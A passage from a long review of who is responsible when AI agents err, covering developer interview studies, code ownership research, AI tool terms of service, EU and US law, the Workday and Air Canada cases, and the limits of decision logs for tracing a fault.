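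Participants said that legislators, employers and clients set the limits of their work. "The clients are in charge," said one. Another relied on the standards of a "highly ethical" employer but couldn't remember what the company's motto stood for. Once a product was in use, participants assigned some of the responsibility to its users and some to the machine, because it could develop in ways its makers had not foreseen. Orr and Davis call this pattern *ethical dispersion*.

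Unlike many of the people Widder and Nafus quote, these practitioners accepted some of the responsibility themselves. They made technical choices that nobody else in the project understood well enough to make, and some worried about those choices. One feared that designers settle trade-offs according to their own experience and overlook the effects on others. Their knowledge made them feel responsible, which fits a line in The Working Prototype: "When you can see every decision your agent makes, you own those decisions."

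But the same knowledge protected practitioners from questions. One said accountability never came up in discussions with clients because the clients didn't know enough about the algorithms to raise it. An agent team could also go unquestioned, even with a clear log, if the hospital can't understand it.

Orr and Davis warn that their participants probably differ from the people who refused to take part. Volunteers for an interview about ethics may care about it more than their colleagues do, in which case both studies would understate how often builders disown problems. Participants were also reluctant to discuss details of their systems, so the interviews are better evidence of general attitudes than of what people did in a particular failure.

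### When the reviewer is a machine

In code review, developers read each other's changes before adding them to a shared program. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) studied how this affects *felt accountability*, a person's sense that they will have to answer for their work. They interviewed 16 software engineers in October 2023 and January 2024, then ran four focus groups with 23 participants. Each group spent an hour reviewing prepared code and another discussing ChatGPT 4's reviews of code that 18 of the 23 had written earlier.

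When colleagues reviewed a change, they shared accountability for it with its author. One participant said that approving someone else's change put him "on the line" too. Another expected to be "the only person responsible" if ChatGPT did the review, since nobody can hold a model accountable. A third expected less accountability overall, because "there is no reputation in the game".

The last two answers are compatible. Replacing a colleague with a machine leaves fewer people who can answer for the code, so more of the responsibility falls on its author. It also removes someone whose good opinion the author wanted, so the author may feel less pressure to do the work well. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) describes a shift from social to personal obligation, in which engineers answer to their own standards instead of to their peers.

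The essay doesn't cover this kind of concentration. It doesn't depend on how much anyone can see, and it may come with weaker accountability. Even with a good log, a developer who works alone with an agent no longer has a colleague to ask awkward questions.

The study is limited as evidence about agents because people wrote the code and the model commented on it, whereas an agent writes or acts and people check it afterwards. Twelve of the 16 engineers had also appeared in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), which found a similar sense of obligation between colleagues, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

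### Owning what an AI wrote

In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) had developers program with three versions of an AI assistant, which gave minimal help, made substantial suggestions or wrote all the code. Each developer tried all three versions, and there were 30 participants according to Camargo (2026) in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*. The developers felt less that the code was theirs with each increase in the AI's contribution. They also felt less responsible when the AI did more, though their sense of responsibility never disappeared. Their willingness to accept accountability for software in actual use stayed about the same.

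*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students whose agents wrote both the specification and the code, and found similar doubts about ownership. 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, while 48% disagreed. Many claimed the ideas but not the code, and one compared the AI to a bricklayer working under an engineer's supervision. *Exploring Emerging Norms of AI Disclosure in Programming Education* (2026) asked 94 computer science students to judge invented scenarios. Their views on attribution depended mainly on how much the AI had helped and how much the person had refined the result.

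The survey also provides the closest thing to a test of legibility. Students who had read more of the agent's code felt more ownership of it, with a correlation of 0.43, though the sample is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.7. Causation could also run the other way, since students who already feel a project is theirs have more reason to read its code. A favourable attitude to coding agents correlated slightly more strongly with ownership, at 0.50.

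Experienced developers who write publicly about agents make much firmer claims. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines four of them and finds that all four leave ownership of the outcome with the human. Armin Ronacher judges every line as if he had written it himself. Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. He also complains of junior engineers who hand colleagues huge, untested changes and expect the reviewers to find the faults. One quoted practitioner admits to no longer reading much code.

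There is also some evidence of what developers do. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of 508 agent-generated files in which people made 83.2% of the recorded changes, though the figure doesn't show whether those people had asked the agent for the code. The paper also reviews research from before agents, which found that developers fixed about half of their own defects and gave a sense of responsibility for their own code as their main reason. If that sense weakens when an agent writes the code, developers may be less likely to fix its defects.

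None of these studies compared developers who had a decision log with developers who didn't. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) observes that reviewers accept or reject a model's changes without seeing its reasoning, and *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review, advises organisations to make AI-generated work traceable. Neither shows that developers who get such records feel more responsible.

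It is also easier to take responsibility for code than for a conversation, because a developer can read an agent's code before anyone runs it. GitHub, which sells a coding assistant, reports from its own interviews that reviewers questioned a model's changes as closely as a colleague's. The agent team cannot review the false invitation first, because it reaches the candidate one second after the model produces it. Developers who are willing to answer for code they have reviewed may not be willing to answer for messages they never saw.

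### The essay's developer compared with the samples

The essay's developer claims responsibility for "every context decision, every escalation, every failure recovery". This is believable as a report of one person's attitude, and the four practitioners show that others share it. But all five chose to write publicly about their work, and their reputations depend on taking it seriously. Most of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed had not publicly championed responsibility, and they claimed much less of it for themselves.

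The log is also only one of several differences between the essay's developer and those participants. The developer wrote the code, knows its purpose and works close to the people it affects. Widder and Nafus's participants believed they had more control the closer they were to a specific use, so closeness alone might explain much of the developer's attitude. It can't explain all of it, because the virtual-reality firm's technical lead was close to his customers and wanted to be further away.

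A log might matter most at large scale. One of Widder and Nafus's participants knew all his current clients, but expected to lose track of what they did with the software if he ever had 10,000. The essay's developer accepts responsibility for 10,000 interviews every week. Traces make that attitude easier to sustain, because the developer can look up any interview that goes wrong. But they may not have produced the attitude, since someone who already felt responsible would be more likely to build them.

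### Feeling responsible and being held accountable

Almost all of this evidence concerns what people feel or say they would accept. Seo and colleagues' participants said they would accept accountability for software in use, but no manager or customer was there to demand it. In Bovens's terms, they showed accountability as a virtue, but the study did not test accountability as a mechanism, in which others hold a person to account.

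A person can be held accountable without feeling responsible, or the reverse. A student may feel that the code belongs to the agent and still fail the course if it doesn't run. The terms of service for coding agents usually make the user legally responsible, whatever the user feels. The practitioner whose clients never asked about accountability felt responsible but had nobody to answer to.

Camargo illustrates the difference with an invented case. A model writes an expression that divides by zero, a developer approves it without reading it carefully, and the resulting crash stops a student from enrolling at a university. Knowing that the model wrote the expression, or how the developer feels about the code, doesn't settle who should have caught the error or who must now get the student enrolled. Camargo argues that even a complete record would leave such questions open, because assigning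 responsibility requires a duty, a contribution, and evidence that connects them.

Camargo also asks whether people would describe their relation to the code the same way after a success as after a failure, and notes that the programming studies don't show this. Developers might say "my code" while it works and "the model's code" when it breaks. The older interviews can't show this either, because Orr and Davis published theirs in January 2020 and Widder and Nafus finished their paper by September 2022, before agents built on language models were in common use. Researchers could find out by interviewing teams that build agents soon after a real incident, once before they read the log and once after.

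## What contracts, statutes and courts assign

A developer who feels no responsibility for an agent's mistake may still have agreed to pay for it. Contracts and statutes can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, and courts can assign it afterwards. The assignment often doesn't depend on who could see how the software reached its decision.

### Terms of service

Firms that supply AI tools state in their terms of service who bears the risk of mistakes. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine coding tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Cursor. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by subject, such as ownership, liability and use of data. Suppliers commonly gave users the rights to the tool's output and made them responsible for checking it and for the consequences of using it.

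OpenAI's terms assign the output to the user, who must judge whether it is accurate and suitable. Anthropic's customers use its services at their own risk, and its terms cap the firm's total liability at $100 or a sum based on what the customer paid, whichever is greater. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains require users to indemnify them, or cover their losses, if certain uses lead to a claim. OpenAI offers business customers some indemnity, but withdraws it from those who switched off or ignored the relevant safety features.

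Treude thinks this division made sense when a tool suggested a line of code and a programmer accepted or rejected it. The terms treat everything an agent does as use by the customer, however many steps the agent took alone. He doubts the division still works when nobody watches each step. He recommends tools that record prompts, actions and model versions, so that customers can realistically do the checking they agreed to.

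If the team that built the hospital's recruitment program accepted terms like these, it took on responsibility for the model's false sentence when it signed up. The essay's developer also holds this team responsible, but the terms apply whether or not the team keeps a log. The model's opacity doesn't spread this responsibility either, since the supplier passes it to a customer who cannot see inside the model. The open-source licences of LangChain and Pydantic AI similarly disclaim liability, so the team would be unlikely to recover money from the framework maintainer.

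These documents bind only the parties that agree to them. The candidate never accepted OpenAI's terms, so they cannot take away a claim the law gives her. Treude studied the standard terms for coding tools as of February 2026, and a large customer may negotiate better ones.

### A duty to check, and no record of checking

If a contract requires the customer to check the output, a later dispute may depend on whether anyone did. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, looked for records that could show this. They archived 121 items, including the documentation of four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven suppliers. They followed a piece of work through nine events, from assigning the task to deploying the finished code. For each event they noted who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences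 and what record remains.

None of the documentation described a record showing that the user had carried out the check. The records show that somebody approved a change or merged it into the main program, but not that they examined it. GitHub's audit log keeps an entry for 180 days showing that a person submitted a review, but the entry has no field for whether the review approved the change or only commented on it. GitHub does display approvals on the page for each change, but that page doesn't show what the reviewer looked at either.

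The contracts and the software also describe the work in different terms. Five of the nine events, including review and merging, appear in none of the 18 policy documents. Words for the other four appear only in unrelated senses, such as the assignment of a contract to another company. The duty to check therefore covers "output" in general, and no clause specifies when the customer must check it.

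Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion, but Cursor also offers a feature that rates the risk of each code change and approves those below a threshold the customer has set. Farrag and Saber accept that the customer probably remains responsible under the contract even after delegating the evaluation. They object that the documented record doesn't distinguish this approval from a person's, so nobody can later use it to tell whether the customer evaluated anything. GitHub announced a similar option on September 1, 2026, which is off by default.

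Many tools can stop work until it has been checked. Farrag and Saber describe 15 mechanisms that do this, such as a rule that prevents Copilot from merging its own changes. But customers can turn 13 of the 15 on or off, or may be able to bypass them. Even when approval is compulsory, reviewers can give it without checking the work, since the software requires only a click.

Treude found that suppliers consistently require users to check output, but Farrag and Saber found exceptions. GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review, test and validate output, but three documents for its large customers impose no such duty. Replit disclaims responsibility for accuracy without telling users to check anything. Farrag and Saber add that other law may create a duty that a contract leaves out.

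These results need some caution because the paper is an unreviewed preprint, now in its second version, and it is hard to prove that something appears nowhere in a large body of documentation. Farrag and Saber originally made eight formal claims that something was absent. Readers who had not made those claims refuted five of them, and one of the other three needed a qualification. The main finding about missing records was not among the eight, and later readings of the pages supported it, but Farrag and Saber suggest weighing it against that error rate.

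They also studied what suppliers publish, not what happens in practice, and report no dispute that anyone lost because a record was missing. They cite a peer-reviewed study in which researchers inspected 717 agent-written changes by hand. Of the accepted changes, 5.5% showed no visible interaction, and 33.1% of the rejected changes had no observable reason for rejection. Reading a change leaves no trace, so someone may still have read these.

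A recruitment contract could avoid this problem by specifying what must be recorded as well as what recruiters must do. If recruiters must verify each invitation, the program could store the calendar entry shown on the recruiter's screen when she approved the invitation. This wouldn't prove that she read the entry, but it would show whether she had the information she needed.

### Compulsory logs in the European Union

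The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, including software intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A program that only booked appointments might qualify for an exception for narrow procedural tasks, but one that screens nurses and passes on the qualified ones probably would not.

The Act gives most duties to the *provider*, the party that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The agent team is normally the provider of the recruitment program. The hospital is the deployer, and OpenAI has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

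Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) gives the deployer the same duty. Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period.

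Each party must keep only the logs under its control. If the program runs on the agent team's servers, the hospital may have no logs to keep, and could comply without being able to look up any conversation. If the team's engineers can see only what the hospital chooses to send them, the position is reversed. The hospital can ask for a contract term that gives it a copy of the logs, but Article 26(6) doesn't oblige the team to provide a copy.

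The Act also leaves most of the log's content open. It lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for recruitment, so providers must decide, with help from technical standards, whether to record the text sent to the model, the model's version or a failed calendar search. A log with only the time and wording of each outgoing message might not meet Article 12's purposes, but the article doesn't specify exactly which other entries are required.

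The Act also does not give the candidate a right to read the log. The provider must give the authorities access to it if they make a reasoned request. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role, but a false invitation may not count as such a decision. EU data protection law gives the candidate a separate right to request her own personal data, which could include her messages and the program's replies.

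The Act's requirement for technical documentation may be more useful for the missing calendar check. The provider must document the main design choices and the reasons for them, include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, and keep the documentation for ten years. If an authority found no test of calendar failures in it, the authority could ask the team why.

None of this applies to the recruitment program yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, regulators will respond to a breach with orders and fines, and the Act itself will not compensate the candidate.

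### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act covers responsibility along the supply chain. A hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk program already on the market if it puts its own name on the program, although its contract with the original provider may divide the duties differently. The hospital also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the program, for example if its IT staff let the program reject applicants when the original provider had designed and assessed it only to make recommendations.

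A party can become a provider without writing any software. Suppose a hospital manager instructs a general-purpose chat program, which nobody had sold for recruitment, to rank nurses. This changes the program's intended purpose and makes it high-risk, so the hospital takes on the provider's duties, including those on logs and documentation, even though it may know far less about the program than the firm that built it.

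In these cases the original provider stops being the provider of that system, but must still supply information and reasonable technical access. This duty does not apply if it clearly stated that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. The original provider's terms of use can therefore affect how much help a hospital gets after taking on the provider's role.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the firms that supply its components, covering the information and access the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. If the agent team uses OpenAI's model and an open-source framework, it needs an agreement with OpenAI but not with the framework maintainer, so it has to work out for itself how the framework handles a failed search.

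These rules place most duties for any one system on a single provider. Which party that is depends on whose name is on the product, who modified the system and who set its purpose. The agent team is in the same position whether it writes the loop by hand or builds the program on a framework, although the essay's distinction between legible and opaque agents might suggest otherwise.

### Product liability and withheld evidence

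The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss alone, so the candidate could not use it to recover a day's pay and a train fare.

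The same fault could cause more serious harm. Suppose an agent reminds patients at home to take their medicine. A search of the medical records fails, the framework passes on an empty result, and the model invents a dose that puts a patient in hospital.

The firm that built and sold this agent is liable as the manufacturer, even if the defect came from a component it chose to include, so the patient doesn't have to find the faulty layer before claiming. She can also claim against the maker of a defective component if it made the whole product defective. The directive gives component makers a defence if the fault lay in the product's design, so a model supplier might argue that the manufacturer had left out a check. The directive doesn't cover free software that developers supply outside commercial activity. A volunteer who maintains a framework would therefore not be liable, but the firm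 that built it into a commercial product would be liable for its defects.

When two or more firms are liable for the same damage, they are *jointly and severally* liable. The patient can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that firm can then seek contributions from the others. The firms therefore bear the cost of disputing which layer failed, and although the dispute may last years, it need not delay the patient's payment. A manufacturer can, however, agree by contract to give up its claim against a small firm that supplied defective software. If it does, it bears that firm's share itself.

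The patient may still struggle to prove the defect, since the firms hold most of the evidence. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the directive lets the court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the firm to present the evidence in a form she can understand, which would help with a log that only an engineer can read. If the firm fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the firm can try to rebut this. The patient must still prove causation, but a court can presume that too in some cases, particularly where technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult.

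This resembles the penalty for missing records that would remove a firm's incentive to keep none, but a firm can disclose only what it has. A firm that never kept a log isn't hiding one, and it is less clear that a court would presume a defect for that reason alone. A court may also presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules, and the directive's preamble applies this to products that lack legally required logging equipment. For most AI products, this will help little until the AI Act's logging duties begin.

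EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Claimants will rely on those national laws, so if a country misses the deadline, its courts could keep applying the older rules for a time. The directive also doesn't create a general claim for careless use of AI. The European Commission proposed separate rules for that in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, so national law still governs most such claims.

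### Autonomy as a defence in California

Under California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the agent team nor the hospital could therefore defend itself by saying that the model had invented a time on its own.

The rule removes an excuse but does not create liability. The candidate would still have to prove that a defendant breached a duty to her and caused her loss. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. For example, the agent team could argue that the hospital had promised to approve every invitation.

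Foreseeability remains relevant under AB 316, so the law does not fully close Matthias's responsibility gap. A firm could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected this particular failure. That argument is more plausible for a forged calendar entry than for an invented interview time.

### Shares of fault in Colorado

Colorado's law divides fault more explicitly, but only in cases of discrimination. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, and it replaces the state's 2024 AI law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers technology that materially influences decisions about employment, housing, lending and similar matters. From January 1, 2027, developers must give deployers documentation of a system's intended uses, known limitations and instructions for human review. Developers and deployers must both keep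 records showing their compliance for at least three years. An applicant who receives an adverse decision can request human review.

When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the law allocates fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share. The law firm Lathrop GPM explains that a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed to by contract. The deployer is liable for its own acts and omissions, including uses the developer never intended. The law does not add to the joint and several liability that already existed in the state.

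Suppose a court awards an applicant $10,000 and finds the agent team 70% at fault and the hospital 30%. If each defendant owes only its own share and the agent team is bankrupt, the applicant receives $3,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $10,000 from the hospital. The percentages, and any record that affects them, therefore matter to her as well as to the defendants. Juries already divide fault this way in other fields. In 2025, a Florida jury divided it between Tesla and a driver.

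The law also voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). An agent team couldn't rely on a clause that made the hospital pay for discrimination the team had caused, even if the hospital had clearly agreed to it.

A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026). The state's attorney general enforces the law's other duties, and individuals cannot sue over a breach of those duties alone.

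### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the case from that first complaint.

Workday says that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control of their hiring. The statement appears in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*.

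American employment discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In this legal sense, an agent is a person or firm that acts on another's behalf and under its control. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. He alleged that employers had delegated part of their traditional work to Workday's tools, which took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing supported the idea that it recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

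The judge also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims concern *disparate impact*, where a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* quotes the court's reasoning that an employer cannot escape liability by handing a function like hiring to someone else. Delegation can therefore leave two parties liable instead of one.

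This theory is harder to defend if an employer can't see how Workday's software ranks people. The employer may then lack control over the software, in which case Workday might be an independent contractor rather than an agent. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, which an employer can have without using it. The employer can switch off a feature, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. American agency law also accepts that an agent can exercise professional judgement that the other party has no right to direct. This answer is convincing, but it is one scholar's argument and would not cover a firm that only supplied a database without scoring anyone.

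In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. The district court disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal before the case ends.

The latest dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to certify broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that these classes could include millions of people, and that on November 10 Workday opposed certifying them and asked her to break up the existing group. Workday argued that each customer sets up and uses the software differently, that employers make their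 own decisions, and that nobody has shown its tools evaluated most of the applications. Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing on the broader classes for March 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether to break up the existing group. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

This part of the case is the best legal support for the essay's claim about opacity. Mobley was able to name a defendant despite the layers, but Workday's thousands of customers use different settings, so each applicant may have to prove what happened to their own application, which many could not afford to do. Records showing which tool scored which application, and with what settings, would answer some of Workday's objections. The records might also confirm those objections if they showed that most customers had never switched the tools on.

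### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

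British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that website.

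Rivers found the airline liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link and read the correct policy. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

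The tribunal reached this result without anyone tracing the fault. It didn't need to know who had built the chatbot, which model it used or whether the error came from a search, and Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt's evidence was a screenshot of the conversation. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible as the deployer, because the airline had made the statement to the public through its own website.

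The decision is a limited precedent because it doesn't bind other courts or tribunals, the sum was small, and Air Canada's defence was unusually weak. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have defended itself better against the negligence claim. But the reasoning relies on ordinary law about false statements, and many countries have similar law, so other courts could easily follow it.

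### The rules applied to the interview slot

The hospital's program misled the candidate in roughly the way Air Canada's chatbot misled Moffatt. It gave her false information in the hospital's name, and she lost a day's pay and a fare by reasonably relying on it. The rules apply differently to the agent team and the hospital.

| Rule | Agent team | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier's terms | Must check the model's output | Not a party, unless it signed up itself |
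| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Provides logging, keeps the logs it controls and documents its tests | Keeps the logs it controls and assigns competent people to oversee the program |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Not liable for a financial loss alone | Not liable for a financial loss alone |
| California's AB 316 | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
| Colorado's law, from January 2027 | Bears its share of fault for discrimination | Bears its share of fault for discrimination |
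| Reasoning in *Mobley* | May be liable for discrimination as the hospital's agent | Remains liable for discrimination |
| Reasoning in *Moffatt* | Not addressed | Liable for a careless false statement |

The candidate's simplest claim is against the hospital, and the message on her phone may be all the evidence she needs of what the hospital told her. Suing the agent team would be harder because she has no contract with it. Many legal systems are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial loss between parties who had no dealings with each other, although the message did come from the team's program.

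The discrimination rules would matter if the failures followed a pattern. Suppose the calendar search works when candidates write in English but fails when they write in Spanish, so that mostly Hispanic nurses travel to interviews that don't exist. One candidate's log would show only a single failed search, so finding the pattern would require comparing hundreds of logs. If such a case succeeded under Colorado's law, the agent team could be partly liable for selling a program it had never tested in Spanish, and the hospital could be partly liable for ignoring complaints. If the agent team had documented the program as suitable only for English and the hospital used it in Spanish anyway, the team might not be liable at all.

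The log matters most after the hospital has paid the candidate and wants its money back from the agent team. It could count against either of them, depending on their contract. For example, if the hospital had agreed to keep the calendar service running, the recorded error would help the team.

Contracts can also limit how much money a log helps recover. Suppose 40 candidates receive false invitations during one calendar failure, and the hospital pays each of them $200, for a total of $8,000. The hospital can use the log to prove that the agent team broke its promise to check every time, but the contract caps the team's liability at one month's fee of $500. The hospital recovers $500 and bears the other $7,500. If the team then asks OpenAI for the $500, OpenAI can point out that the team accepted responsibility for checking the output when it signed up.

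## What decision logs can and cannot show

The hospital's claim against the agent team depends on what the log proves. A good log can establish what happened. Finding the cause usually requires an experiment as well as the log, and judging whether the decision was justified on the evidence available at the time requires records of what people knew.

### The six lines, one at a time

Each of the six entries in the log of the invented interview slot shows that something happened, provided nobody has altered the log, but each also leaves a question unanswered.

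| Entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| 14:02:07, candidate asks about Thursday | Her exact words, and which Thursday she meant |
| 14:02:08, framework sends instructions (version 12) and nine messages | The wording of version 12, the format of the messages, and what any earlier messages contained |
| 14:02:10, model requests a calendar search | Whether the search was for free times or existing bookings |
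| 14:02:11, calendar returns an error, framework passes on an empty result | Why the calendar failed, and who decided to turn errors into empty results |
| 14:02:13, model produces the invitation | Why it produced a time, and exactly which model ran |
| 14:02:14, messaging service delivers the invitation | Who decided that messages could go out unchecked |

The six lines would be the same whether the program searched for free times or for existing bookings, but the difference affects where the fault lies. If it searched for free times, an empty result meant there were none, and the invitation contradicted the only evidence in the model's context. If it searched for existing bookings, an empty result meant there were none, so ten o'clock looked free. The invitation then fitted the evidence, and the fault lay in the framework, which had replaced a failure with false information.

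A fuller log would include the details of each request, but some guidance doesn't require them, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit records. They include the action requested but not its details, such as a message's recipient. A log could meet that minimum with the entries "calendar search" and "send message", leaving out Thursday and ten o'clock.

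*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term *harness* for all the code that runs between calls to the model, and locates the problem there because this code either captures the evidence or loses it. In the hospital's program, the harness includes the framework and the agent team's own code. A team that writes its own harness can decide what to record, which supports the essay's preference for a hand-written loop. But a hand-written loop can also turn an error into an empty result, and its author may not think to log the error.

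### Which program was running

The second entry refers to "version 12" of the instructions. Suppose an engineer edits version 12 the next day without changing its number, adding a rule that the program must never offer a time missing from the calendar. Anyone who later looks up version 12 will find a rule that the program seems to have broken.

A *content hash* would reveal the edit. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from some content, and changing even one character produces a different string. If the log contained the hash of the instructions, the edited text would not match it. A version number stays the same until somebody changes it. The team would still have to keep the old text, because the instructions can't be recovered from the hash.

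*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a company that released an AI system based on test records that did not identify what was tested. The identity field was empty in all fourteen records, and the one surviving identifier was the same for two different releases. In Azarang's terms, the release was not *justifiable*, because nobody could show that the evidence available at the time supported releasing that particular system.

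Azarang then surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms, of which 20 build and release software and 27 serve models or run agents. He looked for a hash that covers everything affecting an agent's behaviour, including the model version, instructions, tool definitions and settings. None of the platforms recorded such a hash by default, though two offered a partial version that customers had to switch on. By default, 16 of the 27 model-serving and agent platforms saved the configuration, or most of it, under a fixed version number or name.

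These fixed versions help because the platforms promise not to change them, but other parts of the system can still change. On Vercel, a team's routing rules can change which model answers without creating a new version of the program. Google's Vertex AI saves permanent revisions, but they contain the addresses of files, not the files themselves. Ollama's hash covers the model, its instructions and its parameters, but not the settings of the service that runs it. OpenAI plans to shut down its versioning of prompts and agents on November 30, 2026, after which customers will have to keep these records themselves.

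The survey is an unreviewed preprint by one independent author, who used Anthropic's Claude to grade the documentation. Claude graded every platform twice, the second time without access to the first grades. The two sets agreed about the full hash on 43 of the 47 platforms. In the other four, the first grade credited the platform with a default hash and Azarang's final grade did not. These changes favour his conclusion, although the second set had already found no platform with a default hash. He also studied what companies say their products record, which may differ from what the products do.

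An agent team could hash its own instructions, tool definitions and settings with a few lines of code and add the result to every log, without waiting for the platforms. It could not hash OpenAI's model, because OpenAI keeps the model's files only on its own computers.

### Finding the faulty step

Even with a complete log, somebody has to find the mistake in it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this. They collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

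The experts looked for a *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contained several, they chose the earliest. In the hospital's log, correcting the empty result might have led the model to apologise instead of inventing a time, and correcting the invitation would certainly have stopped the candidate from coming. Choosing the earliest decisive error therefore selects the framework's step, while choosing the latest would select the model's. Neither rule could select the missing calendar check, because the log has no entry for it.

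Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a log. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the mistake. At best, the model named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. On logs from the one hand-built system, the best score for steps was only 8.77%.

Newer results are still modest. *DeFA* (2026) gives three sets of results for the one-step-at-a-time method, which named the right agent in 41% to 47% of the same logs and the exact step in 22% to 27%. The method came within three steps of the mistake about 60% of the time, which would save an engineer some reading. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that every model it tested was poor at finding the exact step, and that larger models were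 not consistently better.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes more elaborate methods built by other researchers, which check a first answer repeatedly, map which steps depended on which, or train a model specially for the task. According to the paper, these methods need either a lot of computing power or many logs in which people have already marked the mistake.

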